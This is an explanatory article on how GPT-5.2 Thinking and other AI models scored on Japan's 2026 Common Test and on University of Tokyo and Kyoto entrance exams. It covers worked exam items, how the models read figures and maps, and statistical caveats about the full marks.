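Another item used the letters e and f, which were new on the 2026 answer sheet and let candidates mark hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then A to F for 10 to 15). The item coded a 4 × 4 cross-stitch pattern as four such digits, one for each row, with 1 for a stitched square and 0 for an empty one. A row of 1110 is E, for example. Most people (65.99%) could do this. Candidates then had to combine the pattern 35AD with its mirror images to make an 8 × 8 design, and code the middle 4 × 4 squares.

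1. Only the third and fourth rows of the original reach the middle. These are A and D, or 1010 and 1101.
2. The original is at the top left, so the last two digits of each row count: 10 and 01.
3. The pattern to its right is a mirror image, which adds 01 and 10. The rows become 1001 and 0110, or 9 and 6.
4. The lower half repeats them in reverse order, so the answer is 9669.

Only 28.69% got this right. Each of the four boxes has 16 possible marks, so a random guess would be right about once in 65,000 attempts.

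The hardest item in the paper was about email. Candidates had to say where delivery would fail for three faulty addresses. A mail server first looks up the domain, the part after the @, to find the receiving server, and only the receiving server can check the user name. In the third address both parts were wrong, so delivery stops at the domain, before any server checks the user name. The item had at least seven options, and only 10.23% of candidates answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. According to 加賀, 54% chose the same wrong option in Kawaijuku's survey. 久野 suspects they thought the servers would detect both errors.

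### Certificates and a bear

In question 2A, candidates followed a town office's system through several redesigns. In the first electronic version, residents download a certificate and can alter it before sending it to an employer or school. In the next, residents receive an access code instead and pass it to the employer or school, which uses it to get the certificate directly from the office. But anyone who steals the code can get the certificate too. In the last version, residents submit their own details and the office only confirms that the details are correct, so someone who steals the code learns nothing from it.

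Almost everyone (93.87%) identified the advantages of the first electronic version over paper, but only 36.97% correctly labelled who passes what to whom in the access-code version, a question that required three correct marks.

Question 2B was about cutting a bear out of one photograph and placing it in a landscape. Each pixel is a string of bits, with 0000 for black and 1111 for white, and the software combines images bit by bit. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and NOT swaps 0 and 1. Combining a pixel with white using AND therefore leaves it unchanged, while combining it with black turns it black.

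The method uses a mask that is black where the bear is and white elsewhere. In an invented example, a pixel inside the bear has the value 0110 in the bear photograph and 1010 in the landscape.

1. Landscape AND mask: 1010 AND 0000 = 0000. This leaves a black hole in the shape of the bear.
2. NOT mask: 0000 becomes 1111.
3. Bear photograph AND the reversed mask: 0110 AND 1111 = 0110. This keeps the bear and blackens its surroundings.
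4. The two results combined with OR: 0000 OR 0110 = 0110, the bear's pixel.

Outside the bear the mask is white, and the same steps return the landscape's pixel. Candidates did well on the operations on their own (about 80% and 85%), but only 30.19% recognised from the pictures that one of the steps was an AND. 中野 (2026), a school principal who explains every item in *大学入学共通テスト「情報Ⅰ」解説*, thinks many people found this the hardest question in the paper, although it needs only the three basic operations.

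### A program, line by line

The exam's programs use the center's own notation. 植垣 (2025), who teaches the subject at the Sundai cram school, calls it 共通テスト用プログラム表記, or Common Test program notation. It resembles a simplified Python with Japanese keywords, such as もし…ならば ("if … then") and の間繰り返す ("repeat while"). Vertical bars at the start of a line show which loop or condition that line belongs to. A single = stores a value, and == compares two values.

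Small errors in such notation can affect scores. In August 2026, Japan's education ministry (文部科学省) gave every candidate 5 points on an item in a different exam, the high-school equivalency test, because a program line in similar notation used = instead of ==.

Question 3 was about a school festival where visitors try a game one at a time. Six visitors arrive at 0, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and each plays for 3 minutes. The program stores their times in arrays, which are numbered lists. Touchaku holds the arrival times, Kaishi the starting times and Syuryou the finishing times, so Touchaku[4] is the fourth visitor's arrival. The variable taiken is the length of a game. From the second visitor on, the program repeats three calculations:

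1. Kaishi[i] is the larger of Syuryou[i−1] and Touchaku[i]. A visitor starts on arrival or when the previous visitor finishes, whichever is later.
2. Syuryou[i] is Kaishi[i] + taiken.
3. The wait is Kaishi[i] − Touchaku[i].

| Visitor (i) | Arrives | Previous visitor finishes | Starts | Finishes | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
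| 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 4 |

Candidates first worked out the missing times by hand, and 86.81% succeeded. More than 80% also completed the rule in words. When they filled in the same rule as program code, success rates fell to 53–65%. 加賀 concludes that they understood the procedure but not arrays and functions.

In the last part, the program tries different game lengths, starting from 1 minute, and finds the longest wait for each. It prints a result only if the longest wait, stored in saichou, is under 10 minutes. Candidates had to turn a loop that always ran 15 times into one that stops early, using the condition "(taiken <= 15 and saichou < 10)". They also had to decide where to set the starting values and where to add 1 to taiken. The starting values belong before the loop, because setting them inside it would reset taiken to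 1 on every pass and the program would never end.

The final blank was the number of times the new loop runs.

| Pass | Game length | Waits of the six visitors | Longest wait | Result printed? | Loop continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 min | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 min | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 min | 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 4 min | 0, 1, 4, 2, 5, 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
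| 5 | 5 min | 0, 2, 6, 5, 9, 13 | 13 | No | No |

The answer is 5, because the program has to complete a fifth pass to determine that the wait is too long. It prints only four results, so 4 is an easy mistake. The success rate was 19.63%. 加賀 calls this the lowest in the paper, although the rate for the email item was lower in both his own survey and the official data.

### Cherry blossom

Question 4 used two rules of thumb for estimating when cherry trees bloom. Under the first, the estimated date is the day when daily average temperatures since 1 February add up to more than 400 degrees. The second uses daily maximum temperatures and a total of 600. In Nagoya the trees bloomed on 17 March and the estimates were 19 and 16 March, so the errors were +2 and −1 days.

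A scatter plot set the errors against latitude, with one point for each weather station. Candidates also had correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the points follow a straight line. A coefficient is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

The next item used two box plots. In a box plot, the box covers the middle half of the values, a line inside it marks the median, and the "whiskers" normally extend to the smallest and largest values. One plot showed the 400-degree errors at stations that had days averaging zero degrees or below, and the other showed the errors at the remaining stations. Candidates had to find an error size, in either direction, that at least half of the cold stations reached and none of the others did.

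1. The median for the cold stations was about 16 days, so at least half had errors of 15 days or more.
2. The errors at the other stations ran from −12 to about +6.
3. A limit of 10 days fails because of the −12, which is an error of 12 days. A limit of 15 works.

中野 warns that 10 is a tempting answer for people who look only at the upper end of the second plot. Still, 73.61% got it right.

The hardest item in question 4, which 27.43% of candidates got right, was about correcting the estimates for cold stations. A regression line, the straight line that best fits the points, gave the correction as 0.55 × (number of cold days) + 5.48. For a station with 18 cold days, this is 15.38, which rounds to 15 days. The correction moved the station's estimate from 23 April to 8 April. The trees bloomed on 12 April, so the error shrank from 11 days to 4. About half of the candidates (51.46%) got this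 calculation right.

The hard item asked how well the correction worked in general. The correct answer was that it improved nearly all the estimates, except some at stations with a single cold day. With one cold day, the correction moves the estimate about 6 days earlier, so an estimate that was only 2 days late becomes 4 days early. Even in the stronger group of Kawaijuku's survey, only 33% chose the correct answer. 加賀 suspects that the wording of the options was itself hard to understand.

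### Why the average fell

The human average dropped from 69.26 in 2025 to 56.59, while the number of answer marks rose from 51 to 60. 加賀 thinks the extra volume contributed to the fall. Candidates had 60 minutes for 34 pages and 60 marks, or about a minute per mark including reading. 中野, however, considers the volume just right. Obunsha's analysts think the lower average is a more suitable level after an easy first year.

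As in mathematics, the success rates suggest that lack of time was only part of the reason. The last question had a higher average than questions 1 and 3. Question 1 had the lowest average and contained four of the seven hardest items.

| Item | Success rate | What candidates had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, email | 10.23% | Follow delivery of a message with two errors in the address |
| Q3, loop count | 19.63% | Trace a program to the pass where it stops |
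| Q4, correction | 27.43% | Judge a general statement with exceptions |
| Q1, cross-stitch | 28.69% | Reflect a pattern and code it |
| Q1, memory | 29.39% | Compare a computer's main memory with its storage |
| Q2B, images | 30.19% | Identify a bit operation from pictures |
| Q1, security | 30.31% | Know that backups keep data available |

Some of these items required knowledge, so extra time would not have helped students who lacked it. In the security item, 42% wrongly believed that a firewall directly prevents eavesdropping on a wireless network. 久野 found that many textbooks don't clearly explain the differences between memory and storage. The paper also had fewer easy items. In Kawaijuku's survey, the number with success rates above 90% fell from 11 to 2.

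The paper's length may have lowered scores less visibly, by making people rush through questions they could have solved. That would fit the loop count question, which required a lot of careful work for only 2 points.

### What may have suited the model

LifePrompt's comments in the press don't explain GPT-5.2 Thinking's full marks in this subject, so the reasons have to be inferred from the questions.

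A reasoning model probably gains most over a hurried candidate when tracing a program. A full trace of the five passes covers 30 visits to the game, each with a start, a finish and a wait, which makes 90 small results. None is difficult, and the model can write them all out in its working. People can do the same on paper if they have several minutes to spare. The model probably couldn't run code in this test, though running the program would have made the item trivial.

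Writing things down also helps when there are many conditions to remember, as in the certificate system, where each redesign changes who holds which data. The 34 pages would not have slowed the model down much either.

Knowledge probably helped at least as much. 久野 counted 75 uses of technical terms in the paper, 30 of them in question 1. Many manuals and web pages cover email delivery, firewalls and computer memory, so the items that lowered human scores most may have been among the easiest for the model. The notation should have caused little difficulty either, because it is close to ordinary programming languages.

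The image and cherry questions are less obviously suited to a language model. A candidate who knows how AND works can plan the bear's cut-out, but still has to pick the right picture from a list. The correction item likewise depends on where the points lie in a graph, and careful reasoning would not have made up for misreading them.

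## Which figures the model read correctly and which it misread

LifePrompt and Nikkei's only published finding about figures is that the models interpreted standard geometric shapes and graphs correctly but lost points on maps.

Nikkei reported this on 20 January, and foreign outlets repeated it in two versions. HotNews.ro's *Nota obținută de ChatGPT la examenele de admitere la universitate în Japonia* and Bursa both relay Xinhua's summary, which says the errors involved world maps and explains that AI still struggles with irregular, complex graphics. 세계일보 cites Nikkei directly and mentions colour distinctions between Japan's 47 prefectures and questions that combine maps and graphs. Common Test booklets are normally black and white, so the "colours" were probably greys or patterns. Both versions may be right, since geography papers use both world maps and maps of Japan.

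Both versions describe the models as a group, so readers can't tell which errors were GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The geography scores narrow this down slightly, because items worth 3 or 4 points each allow only certain numbers of misses for a given score.

| Model | Geography score | Points lost | Items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82 | 18 | 5 or 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72 | 28 | 7 to 9 |

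GPT-5.2 Thinking made only 3 of the 15 to 18 errors, so the testers' remark about maps may apply more to Claude and Gemini.

The model's three misses were all 3-point items, so it got all ten 4-point items right, including the one candidates found hardest, answer 23, which only 26.22% got right according to 石井's tables. It correctly answered at least three of the seven geography items with success rates below 50%. LifePrompt hasn't said which three items the model missed, and the tables don't show which items used maps.

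Maps can't explain all the lost points, because the models also lost points in Physics. Gemini scored 81% in Physics, a point below its geography score. 세계일보 reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 96.5% in English, which leaves about 90 points each for its two remaining exams, very likely including Physics. Misread graphs may have caused some of the Physics errors, which would weaken the testers' contrast, but the questions were also hard in themselves.

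### From a page to vectors

OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-5.2. The usual method for models that accept images works roughly as follows, with round numbers for illustration.

1. Software scales the page to a manageable size, say 1,024 × 1,440 pixels.
2. It cuts the page into square patches. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, there are 32 across and 45 down, or 1,440 in all.
3. Each patch of a black-and-white page is a list of 1,024 brightness values. The model multiplies this list by a grid of numbers learned in training, which turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that can represent features such as "a thin line rising to the right".
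4. The model adds information about where the patch was on the page. In symbols, v = Wp + e, where p is the list of brightness values, W is the learned grid and e encodes the position. Without e, the model could not tell a label at the top of a graph from one at the bottom.
5. Many layers of processing then mix information between patches. A fragment of a curve gets linked to the fragments next to it, and a letter to the point it labels.
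6. The resulting vectors join those of the written prompt, and the model generates its working from both.

In the last step, the figure becomes something the model can reason about. The model may write that a curve peaks at 1.5 seconds, and it can then calculate with 1.5 as it would with a number in the question. If the peak was at 1.7, the answer can be wrong even if the rest of the working has no mistakes. The model can consult the image vectors again, but by then its input also includes the mistaken sentence.

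### Where misreadings come from

Resolution is the simplest problem. On an A4 page scaled to 1,440 pixels in height, a character 2 mm tall gets about 10 pixels, which is enough for a capital X but marginal for a kanji with a dozen strokes. If the page is scaled to half that height, the character gets only about 5 pixels, and many kanji become illegible.

The model can read a label correctly and still match it to the wrong object. In a graph with three crossing curves, for example, the letter B may be closer to curve C than to curve B.

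Exact positions are hard to read because a patch is fairly coarse. Suppose the horizontal axis of a graph runs from 0 to 10 and is 320 pixels long. Each unit then takes up one patch, and 3.4 and 3.6 are about 6 pixels apart inside the same patch. The patch's vector has to preserve where the line passes within the square, not merely that a line is there. This often matters little on the exam, since a slightly wrong reading may still lead to the right option.

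Irregular outlines, such as coastlines and prefectural borders, combine all of these difficulties. A model that recognises a circle can infer its whole shape from the centre and radius, but it cannot infer an irregular outline from a few values in this way.

Japan's four main islands span about 1,600 km from north to south, so on a shaded map 320 pixels tall, each pixel would cover 5 km and each patch would cover a square 160 km across. That square has about four times the area of an average prefecture outside Hokkaido. Kagawa, the smallest prefecture, would be about 9 pixels wide. The vector for one patch might therefore have to record which of four or five neighbouring prefectures are dark, light or striped.

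### The figures in the nine papers

The nine papers contain most of the kinds of figure that a school exam can use.

| Type | Example | What the reader needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diagram | Triangle around a circle, Mathematics I and A | Which lines meet or touch, and at which labelled points |
| Drawing of a solid | Close-packed crystal, Chemistry | The arrangement in three dimensions |
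| Function graph | Outlines of cubic curves, Mathematics II, B and C | Turning points, crossings, and the direction at each end |
| Experimental plot | Magnetic peaks from a moving cart, Basic Physics | Positions along an axis |
| Statistical chart | Box plots of blossom estimates, Informatics I | Medians and extremes |
| Table | Normal distribution, Mathematics II, B and C | The cell where a row and column meet |
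| Flow chart | Routes of a resident's certificate, Informatics I | Who sends what to whom |
| Picture | Cut-out of a bear, Informatics I | Which areas are black, white or filled |
| Map | Deep-water circulation, Basic Earth Science | The order of labelled points along a route |

Geometric diagrams and flow charts depend mainly on which parts connect. A triangle drawn badly out of proportion can still be usable if the right lines meet at the right points. Similarly, in a circuit diagram, a reader has to see whether two resistors share both ends or only one, and the length of the wires doesn't matter.

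Plots and charts show values by position, so small errors in reading position can matter. 吉田 says that reading experimental data and graphs was central to the 2026 physics questions. But many such questions require only an order or a trend. In one of the cart questions, for example, it was enough to see that the peaks were evenly spaced.

Tables are probably the easiest type of figure for a language model to read, because they are almost text once it has recognised the characters. The main risk is reading a value from the wrong row.

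### Two kinds of map

GPT-5.2 Thinking correctly answered a Basic Earth Science question about oxygen in deep ocean water. The question combined a world map with a graph, one of the types that 세계일보 lists as a weakness.

The ocean map was unusually easy to put into words, though, because the candidate only needs to learn from it that the water passes point X, then Y, then Z. A model could misjudge every coastline and still get that order right. The model also needs only part of the graph, because once it has found the curves with the most and the least oxygen, the third curve must belong to the remaining point.

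Suppose a geography question shows three small maps of Japan, each shaded to mark the five prefectures that grow the most of one crop. Candidates have to match the maps to apples, rice and mandarin oranges.

1. They recall where the crops grow. Leading apple prefectures are Aomori, Nagano, Iwate, Yamagata and Fukushima. For rice they are typically Niigata, Hokkaido, Akita, Yamagata and Miyagi, and for mandarins Wakayama, Ehime, Shizuoka, Kumamoto and Nagasaki.
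2. The mandarin map is easy to find, because none of its shading is in the north.
3. Most of the shading on the other two maps is in the north, and Yamagata is dark on both. The quickest way to separate them is to check Hokkaido, a large island that is dark only on the rice map.
4. If the question left out Hokkaido, candidates would have to tell Akita from its neighbour Iwate, or notice whether the dark area in the middle of the country was Niigata or Nagano.

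Step 1 is the hard part for many pupils but trivial for a language model, because these rankings appear many times in its training text. Step 4 is easy for pupils who have filled in blank maps since primary school and can see at once which prefecture is dark, but hard for the model, which has to identify the prefecture from a few pixels. This could explain how a model with near-perfect recall lost points in geography but correctly answered the item people found hardest.

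### When the text is enough

A correct answer to a question with a figure doesn't prove that the model read the figure. Even people hardly needed the photograph in the marble question or the drawing of the pyramid in Mathematics I and A. The text of a geometry question usually names the points, gives the lengths and describes what touches what, so a model can set up equations without using the picture.

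Geometric figures may be easier to read than maps because their shapes are regular, as Xinhua's summary suggests. But the text of a geometry problem usually repeats what is in the figure, while a geography question often gives its data only in the map. This difference weakens the testers' contrast between geometric figures and maps. The January scores can't distinguish between these explanations. All three models got full marks in Mathematics I and A, which would be unsurprising even if they had read the diagrams poorly.

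Other items provide better evidence because the model could hardly have answered them from the wording alone. These include the items with outlines of cubic curves, pictures of the bear, peaks in the cart experiment and box plots. It may have reached one or two of the answers by guessing or elimination, but guessing right on all of them would take a lot of luck. Suppose 20 items across the nine papers depended on a figure. A model that answered 90% of such items correctly would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time, and one that answered 99% correctly would do so about 82% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking must therefore have read most of the indispensable figures well.

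A simple, direct test would be to give the model the same exam papers with the figures blanked out and see which questions it still gets right. Those questions would show nothing about how well it reads figures, while the marks lost on the others would measure how much it got from the images. The press accounts of LifePrompt's test mention no such run.

MMMU Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, applies this idea by removing from an older collection the questions that language models could answer from the text alone. It also raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, which makes guessing less useful, and adds a version in which the question itself is part of the image.

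### OpenAI's image-reading scores

OpenAI published results for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four tests of image reading. "With Python" means the model could write and run short programs while it worked.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning, no tools | Questions about charts from scientific papers | 82.1% | 67.0% |
| CharXiv Reasoning, with Python | The same | 88.7% | 80.3% |
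| MMMU Pro, no tools | University-level questions with images | 79.5% | – |
| MMMU Pro, with Python | The same | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Video MMMU, no tools | Questions about educational videos | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, with Python | Locating items in detailed screenshots | 86.3% | 64.2% |

The largest gains were on charts and screenshots. Without tools, the error rate on CharXiv fell from 33.0% to 17.9%, compared with 19.5% for people tested by the benchmark's makers. The error rate on ScreenSpot-Pro, which depends heavily on position, fell from 35.8% to 13.7%. The score on MMMU Pro rose by only 1.4 points, perhaps because many of its questions are hard for reasons other than the image. Part of the gains may also come from more reasoning, since OpenAI ran the new model at the xhigh setting and the old one at high, the maximum for each.

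These figures fit Satoshi Endo's comment about better reading in Japan Today's *ChatGPT gets full marks in 9 Japan unified university entrance exam subjects*, though Endo didn't say whether that meant text or images.

Using Python removed more than a third of GPT-5.2 Thinking's remaining errors on CharXiv. With it, a model can crop and enlarge part of a chart to look again, or measure the height of a bar in pixels. OpenAI recommends turning the tool on for visual tasks like these and warns that ScreenSpot-Pro scores are much lower without it. On a prefecture map, a few lines of code could compare the grey level of each region directly. The model probably didn't have Python in January, so its scores without tools are the better guide to what it could do then.

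The model's 82.1% accuracy on CharXiv is low compared with its full marks in nine subjects. At that accuracy, it would have had about a 2% chance of getting 20 figure questions all right, so the exam's figures were presumably much easier than CharXiv's. Question writers draw figures for 18-year-olds with an hour to spend, and leave out whatever the question doesn't need. Researchers often fit several panels, a dozen curves and a tiny legend into one figure.

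None of the four tests is specifically about maps. The closest example in OpenAI's announcement is a task in which the models had to name the components in a low-quality photograph of a computer's motherboard and draw a box around each. GPT-5.2 labelled the main regions, and its boxes sometimes matched the true locations, while GPT-5.1 labelled only a few parts. OpenAI says that both made clear mistakes. A model that can recognise what is in a picture but is unsure exactly where it is would have the same trouble on a map of 47 prefectures.

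Newer models have at least caught up on mathematical figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest geography score in January, and its successor Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly in Jung's November trial with the South Korean exam. By its own estimate, it answered these and the English reading questions in less than five minutes. The trial didn't include geography, so it is little evidence of how well the model reads maps. Giving a current model January's geography paper would be a quick test, but the answers have been public since then and may be in its training data. Redrawing the maps with different shading would avoid that problem.

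## How far the full marks can be trusted, and later exams in 2026

GPT-5.2 Thinking answered about 261 items in nine papers without a mistake, but there are four main reasons for caution. The model might have seen the questions in training, or it might have had a lucky run. LifePrompt and Nikkei picked out the nine papers only after marking them. A full score also can't show how much harder a paper the model could have passed.

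### Leaked questions

OpenAI's developer page gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training data runs, as 31 August 2025, four and a half months before the exam. Companies sometimes use newer material in the last stages of training, but the model's release on 11 December, five weeks before the exam, sets a firmer limit. Even if OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT after that, it would have had only the two days between the exam and the published scores to add the questions. LifePrompt also blocked web search. A leak would have required one of the exam's writers or checkers to put the questions online months in advance, which is implausible.

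The Common Test is better evidence in this respect than some of the tests in OpenAI's announcement. AIME 2025, on which the model scored 100%, took place in February 2025, half a year before the cutoff, so its problems and solutions could easily have been in the training data.

A more realistic concern is that the model was trained on similar questions. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, point out that paraphrased or restructured versions of test problems can end up in training data even if the test itself does not. Questions like those in the Common Test appear in its past papers, cram schools' mock exams and drill sheets. Counting the isomers of C₄H₈, for example, is a standard exercise that very probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

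Human candidates practise on the same material, so this doesn't make the score unfair, but it means that many of the items tested whether the model could solve a familiar kind of problem with new numbers. Some items had no close predecessor in the exam, such as the mathematics part devoted entirely to sets, and the model got those right too. But similar problems may have appeared in the university textbooks and other countries' exams it was trained on.

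Pyeon and colleagues tried to remove the risk of leakage by testing only models that were already public on the mathematics section of South Korea's national entrance exam, the CSAT, held on 13 November 2025. Seven researchers converted all 46 questions into text and images, and the team began testing within two hours of the questions' release. Models from the GPT-5 family, the predecessors of GPT-5.2, got full marks under some combinations of input format and prompt language. Grok 4, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored above 97 out of 100. Since models slightly older than GPT-5.2 Thinking could get full or nearly full marks on a new national mathematics exam, a leak isn't needed to explain its full marks in mathematics in January.

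### Luck between runs

A language model's answers can vary between attempts, and the accounts of the January test give only one score per exam paper. Pyeon and colleagues limited this variation by minimizing the randomness in their models' choice of tokens.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the model's results vary slightly between runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 99.4% on the February 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The tournament has too few problems for a single run to produce that percentage, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs, and the model must have made a mistake in at least one of them.

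The model made no mistakes in January, but its underlying error rate could still be above zero. Calculating how high it could be starts with the number of scored items in 石井's tables.

| Paper | Items |
|---|---|
| Civics with Politics and Economics | 32 |
| Chemistry | 33 |
| Basic Physics | 14 |
| Basic Chemistry | 16 |
| Basic Biology | 16 |
| Basic Earth Science | 15 |
| Mathematics I and A | 39 |
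| Mathematics II, B and C | 50 |
| Informatics I | 46 |
| Total | 261 |

The total is 262 if the model's answers to the optional question on complex numbers counted, because that question has one more item than the others.

1. Suppose the model has the same probability p of getting any item wrong, and a mistake on one item doesn't affect the others.
2. The probability of getting n items right in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ.
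3. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. With any higher error rate, a run without mistakes would be rarer still.
4. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is where pn = 3, or p = 3/n.
5. With n = 261, that gives 3 ÷ 261, or about 1.15%.

The next table shows what different error rates would mean.

| Error rate per item | Chance of no mistakes in 261 items | Chance of full marks in Mathematics I and A |
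|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 82% |
| 1% | 7% | 68% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 45% |

The result is very hard to reconcile with an error rate of 2%, but it fits well with 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, the model would miss full marks in Mathematics I and A in nearly one in five attempts. LifePrompt's result is therefore compatible with the trial for Toyo Keizai in which GPT-5.2 lost marks in mathematics.

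The assumption of independence is doubtful, especially in mathematics, where one wrong blank can lead to errors in the next five. When mistakes cluster, 261 items provide less information than 261 independent trials. Counting each of the 12 questions or half-questions that a candidate answers in the two mathematics papers as one unit reduces the total from 261 to 184 and raises the bound to 1.6%. The most pessimistic approach treats each paper as one trial, because a badly scanned page or a poor prompt could affect all of it. With only nine trials, the chance of losing marks on the next similar paper could be as high as 28%.

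The model may also have guessed correctly on some items it couldn't solve. If it chose at random among four options whenever it couldn't solve an item, an error rate of 1.15% would mean it couldn't solve about 1.5% of the items.

Repeating the test would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of all nine papers. It should still be possible to run one on a model that hasn't learned the answers, because OpenAI lists a fixed snapshot dated 11 December 2025, before the exam. Ten runs would show how much the model's answers vary, but they would reveal little about its error rate on new questions because they would cover the same 261 items.

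### Nine papers chosen after the marking

The bound of 1.15% is not fair, because the nine papers were selected after the test for having no mistakes. If the model had made a single error in Chemistry, Chemistry would not be on the list, and the remaining eight papers would still have an error rate of zero.

The other six papers suggest how much this matters. GPT-5.2 Thinking missed one item in Japanese history and three in geography. It lost about 20 of the 200 points in Japanese, so it missed at least three items, as none is worth more than 8 points. Its 96.5% in English isn't a possible score on one 100-point paper, so it presumably covers reading and listening together. It would then have lost 7 of 200 points, or at least two items. It lost about 21 points on the remaining two papers, which means at least four more items.

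That makes at least 13 mistakes in roughly 475 items, an error rate of at least 2.7%, which is more than twice the supposed upper bound. If there were exactly 13 mistakes, the same kind of calculation for all 15 papers would give an upper bound of about 4.4%.

A model with no strong or weak subjects could have produced a similar list. If it had a 2.7% chance of error on every item, it would get full marks in the 14-item Basic Physics paper 68% of the time. The chance would be 34% in Mathematics I and A, and 25% in Mathematics II, B and C. Across all 15 papers, it would get about seven full scores on average. Nine is only a little more, so the number of full scores is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 Thinking was better at these nine subjects than at the other six.

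The evidence is stronger for some papers than for others. Gemini and Claude also got full marks in Mathematics I and A, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had already done very well on other mathematics tests. The evidence is weakest for the four basic science papers, which account for nearly half of the nine full scores but have only 61 items between them. On a different run, the model could plausibly have fallen short of full marks in one of them and earned full marks in Japanese history, where it missed only one item.

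The headlines also focused on the best of the models that LifePrompt and Nikkei tested. Picking the top scorer probably did little to inflate the result, because GPT-5.2 Thinking finished 5.5 points ahead of Gemini on average, or more than 80 converted points over the 15 papers, a lead too large to put down to luck.

The average of 96.9% over all 15 papers, which Toyo Keizai put at the start of its article, is the figure least affected by selection. The nine full marks are more useful as a prediction. If the model was that good at mathematics and chemistry, it should also have done well on the next exam in those subjects.

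### The University of Tokyo's written exam

The University of Tokyo held its second-stage exam on 25 and 26 February 2026. LifePrompt gave page images of the exam to the same three models and had Kawaijuku teachers grade the written answers. It published the results on 27 April, along with those for Kyoto University's exam.

The Straits Times gives the scores of GPT-5.2 Thinking and of the best human candidates.

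| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Highest human score |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, sciences | 503 of 550 | 453 |
| Tokyo, humanities | 452 of 550 | 434 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |

The Tokyo totals include the Common Test, which the university scales down to 110 of the 550 points. If the model earned about 97% of those 110 points, it scored roughly 90% on the university's own science exam and 78% on its humanities exam.

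The model again got full marks in mathematics, earning all 120 points in the University of Tokyo's science-track paper, up from 38 the year before, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). VietNamNet identifies the earlier model as o1 and reports nearly full marks in physics and chemistry in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which is based on Nikkei's report, gives scores above 90% in both subjects. It lists full marks in five papers: the science and humanities mathematics papers at both Tokyo and Kyoto, and chemistry at Kyoto.

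Written answers are a much stricter test of mathematics than a mark sheet, which gives candidates options to eliminate and boxes that show how many digits the answer has. In a proof, the candidate has to decide which steps to take and justify each one. A grader can take off points for a gap in the argument even if the result is right, and a correct answer reached by luck gets few points.

In 2025, a high score on the mark-sheet Common Test did not guarantee good written mathematics. ChatGPT scored 91% on the Common Test that year, but o1 earned less than a third of the points in the University of Tokyo's science-track mathematics exam. Asia Business Daily attributes the low result to mistakes in the written explanations and a lack of detail. Teachers who graded in both years found the 2026 arguments much better and far closer to a model answer. The 2026 written result therefore adds information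 beyond the Common Test marks.

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 25% on the University of Tokyo's world history paper, which relies heavily on essays. Graders thought it had the knowledge but connected it poorly, and some answers lost points for exceeding the length limit. Gemini scored 80% on the same paper, so not all language models share this weakness. GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 97% in Japanese history on the January mark sheet. The subjects differ, but the contrast suggests that a mark-sheet score in politics and economics is weak evidence of how well the model would write an essay on the same topics.

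The February exam therefore supports the full marks in the two mathematics papers and Chemistry, and to some extent those in Basic Physics and Basic Chemistry. It provides no comparable check on politics and economics, Informatics I, Basic Biology or Basic Earth Science.

### A second group tries the same exam

Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, separately tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Tokyo exam (*2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る*, 2026). Its staff gave the models the questions immediately after each session, with the wording as text and only the figures and tables as images. They graded the answers against their own solutions and gave partial credit.

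All three models scored at least 80% in both the science and humanities exams. Claude came first with almost 90%, then Gemini, then GPT-5.2. In LifePrompt's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored higher than Claude and Gemini in the sciences. The different ranking isn't surprising, because Nagase used newer versions of Claude and Gemini, released that month. The announcement also doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.2 took part. GPT-5.2's scores were fairly similar in the two tests. It got at least 80% but under 90% in Nagase's grading, and approximately 90% and 78% in LifePrompt's.

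All three models got full marks in the humanities mathematics paper. For GPT-5.2, this matches LifePrompt's result, with different input and different graders.

The models in both tests also had trouble with figures. VietNamNet reports that those in LifePrompt's test still had difficulty with charts, and Nagase's staff saw models struggle to take information from diagrams. In one question, candidates had to draw their result in the plane, and Claude derived the formulas but couldn't produce the drawing. The question was probably in the science mathematics paper, since every model got full marks in humanities mathematics. LifePrompt's graders gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 120 out of 120 on the science paper, so either it produced an acceptable drawing or the graders accepted a description.

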